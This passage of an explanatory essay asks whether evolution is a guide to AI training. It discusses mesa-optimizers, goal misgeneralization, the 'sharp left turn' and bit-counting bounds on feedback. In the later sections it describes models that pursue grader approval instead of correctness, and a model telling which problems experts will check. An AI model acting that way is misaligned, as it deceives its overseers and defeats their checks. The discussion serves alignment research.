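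The usefulness of each training operation also changes from year to year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her assumption about better algorithms. She expected them to make each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year, but the actual figure was about 3. Over six years, the first rate compounds to a factor of about 5 and the second to more than 700. We therefore can't use an estimate of evolution's computation to work out how much a training run needs unless we also know how efficient the run will be.

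### Is evolution a precedent for training?

Some researchers draw a lesson from evolution that doesn't depend on how much optimization it did. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and often use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI system to pursue one goal could likewise produce a system with other goals. Evan Hubinger and co-authors developed the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective a "mesa-optimizer," and point out that its objective may differ from the one used in training.

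Soares also argues that an AI system's abilities could suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behavior does not. He calls this a "sharp left turn." Human abilities grew quickly once culture took off, although our genes had changed little.

Pope replies that this jump happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. A brain that makes two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. But most animals' learning is lost when they die. Pope calculates that once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by saving learning that was previously lost, because they already put most of their computation into training one large model and keep the result.

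The figure of 100,000 assumes that a brain update and a generation of selection accomplish the same amount, which nobody has measured. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better, so the true ratio could be higher. His main point requires only a large imbalance between lifetime learning and selection, which is very plausible. Critics object that some animals also pass on what they learn, as songbirds do with their songs. That weakens the claim that culture began with humans, but it doesn't show that AI training has the same imbalance.

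Pope also argues that contraception doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment, because a person born today never learned in the ancestral environment. Today's people and their distant ancestors are more like two separate training runs that started from similar genes but used different data. He therefore thinks we should compare AI training with learning during a human life.

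In a discussion of this question, *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward system. Cotra's figure of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses works out to at least 16,000 per bit of DNA, which supports this view. Byrnes adds that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. He still considers evolution a perfectly good example of how a system trained with a reward need not want the reward or even know what it is.

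Gradient descent acts more directly than selection, because it changes the network that produces the behavior instead of the genes for building one. But developers still choose the training signal by looking at outputs. If two sets of weights give the same outputs on all the training data, they have the same loss, even if one would behave very differently on other inputs.

The comparison also depends on how people use AI systems. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt and lose what it learned when the conversation ends. In this case, training the weights corresponds to evolution, and learning within the conversation corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Future systems that do much more of their learning after training would fit the evolutionary comparison better. Pope expects that AI systems could speed up AI research enough to cause very rapid progress, but he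 thinks we should study that process directly.

A reasonable middle position is to base an initial guess on evolution and give it less weight as more specific evidence arrives. Before anyone had trained a capable network, evolution was one of very few searches known to have produced minds. Today researchers can train a model on a known objective and test what it does in new situations. Such experiments are better evidence about similar models than the history of human desires is, though they may be weaker evidence about much more capable ones.

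### How many bits does it take to choose a goal?

Counting bits can make part of this dispute more precise. If training would produce some property by chance with probability 2^−k, producing it reliably takes about k bits of feedback.

To see why, suppose a training run receives b bits of feedback, and we replace them with coin flips. The coin flips match the real feedback with probability 2^−b, and when they do, the run has exactly the same result. So if the real feedback produces the property with probability q, the coin flips must produce it with probability at least q × 2^−b. Since we called that probability 2^−k,

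b ≥ k + log₂ q.

Suppose a certain property would appear in about one in a million (1 in 2^20) training runs if coin flips determined the feedback, so k is 20. Ten pass-or-fail rewards can raise its probability to at most about 1 in 1,000. Twenty could be enough to produce it reliably if each provides a full bit of information relevant to that property.

Even a short reinforcement learning run passes this test. With 5.3 million rewards, the limit rules out almost nothing anyone would want to train. But rewards count toward k only if they depend on the property. Suppose one model tries to give correct answers, while another tries to give answers the grader will accept. If the grader makes no mistakes during training, both models earn the same rewards, and a billion more episodes would provide no evidence about which one we have.

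Natural selection had the same problem. As long as animals that wanted sex had as many descendants as animals that wanted descendants, selection could not favor the second group, no matter how many animals lived or how many operations their brains performed. This part of the precedent also applies to gradient descent, because it depends on the feedback rather than on what the search changes.

Unlike selection, developers can deliberately create situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior. Suppose they include problems on which the usual grader is wrong and have experts score the answers. If a model that aims to please the grader fails half of these problems, while one that aims to be correct always passes, each pass doubles the odds that the model is the second kind. Ten passes in a row would raise those odds from 1 in 1,000 to about even. This works only if the model can't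 tell which problems the experts will check.

Pretraining provides far more feedback, but most of it concerns things that come up constantly, such as grammar. If a property affects one token in a billion and each of those tokens carries 0.01 bits about it, then 15 trillion tokens provide about 150 bits. That could be plenty for one simple property, but not for a detailed set of values that takes thousands of bits to specify. Pretraining can also make later training easier by making a property more common. If it raises a behavior's frequency from one in a million to one in four, later training needs to supply only 2 more bits.

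The bound has several weaknesses. It gives only the minimum feedback a search needs, and with parity functions a search can have plenty of feedback and still make no progress. Also, k is unknown for the properties people care about most, because nobody can run enough coin-flip versions of a large training run to measure it. And a property doesn't always need feedback of its own. If nearly every network that can write working programs can also follow instructions, then rewarding working programs selects for both. We can't determine by counting bits whether honesty or good intentions come with other abilities in this way.
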